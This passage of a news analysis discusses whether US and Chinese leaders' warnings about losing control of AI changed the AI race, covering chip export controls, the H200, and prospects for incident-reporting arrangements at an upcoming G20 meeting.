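Neither government announced a limit on AI development at any of the three presidential meetings between May and November. If Chinese developers did slow down, American chip controls are a more likely reason than fear of losing control of AI, though the effect of the chip controls is also uncertain. The best chip China could buy with an American licence in November was Nvidia's H200, but Bessent said China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. A country that spends heavily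 to catch up in chips is racing harder in one respect, even if its AI improves more slowly for a while.

There is no good evidence that the warnings sped up the race either. The United States was already trying to win, and China was already trying to depend less on American technology. Three months is also too short to see much change in spending, because companies sign contracts for data centres and chips years ahead. The warnings may have affected budgets that nobody has published yet.

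Governments did become at least a little more willing to negotiate. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will also have to deal with tariffs and the expiring truce. They could use the meeting to specify which incidents each country must report and who will answer when the other calls. Both governments would then have to describe in writing what losing control of their own AI would look like.
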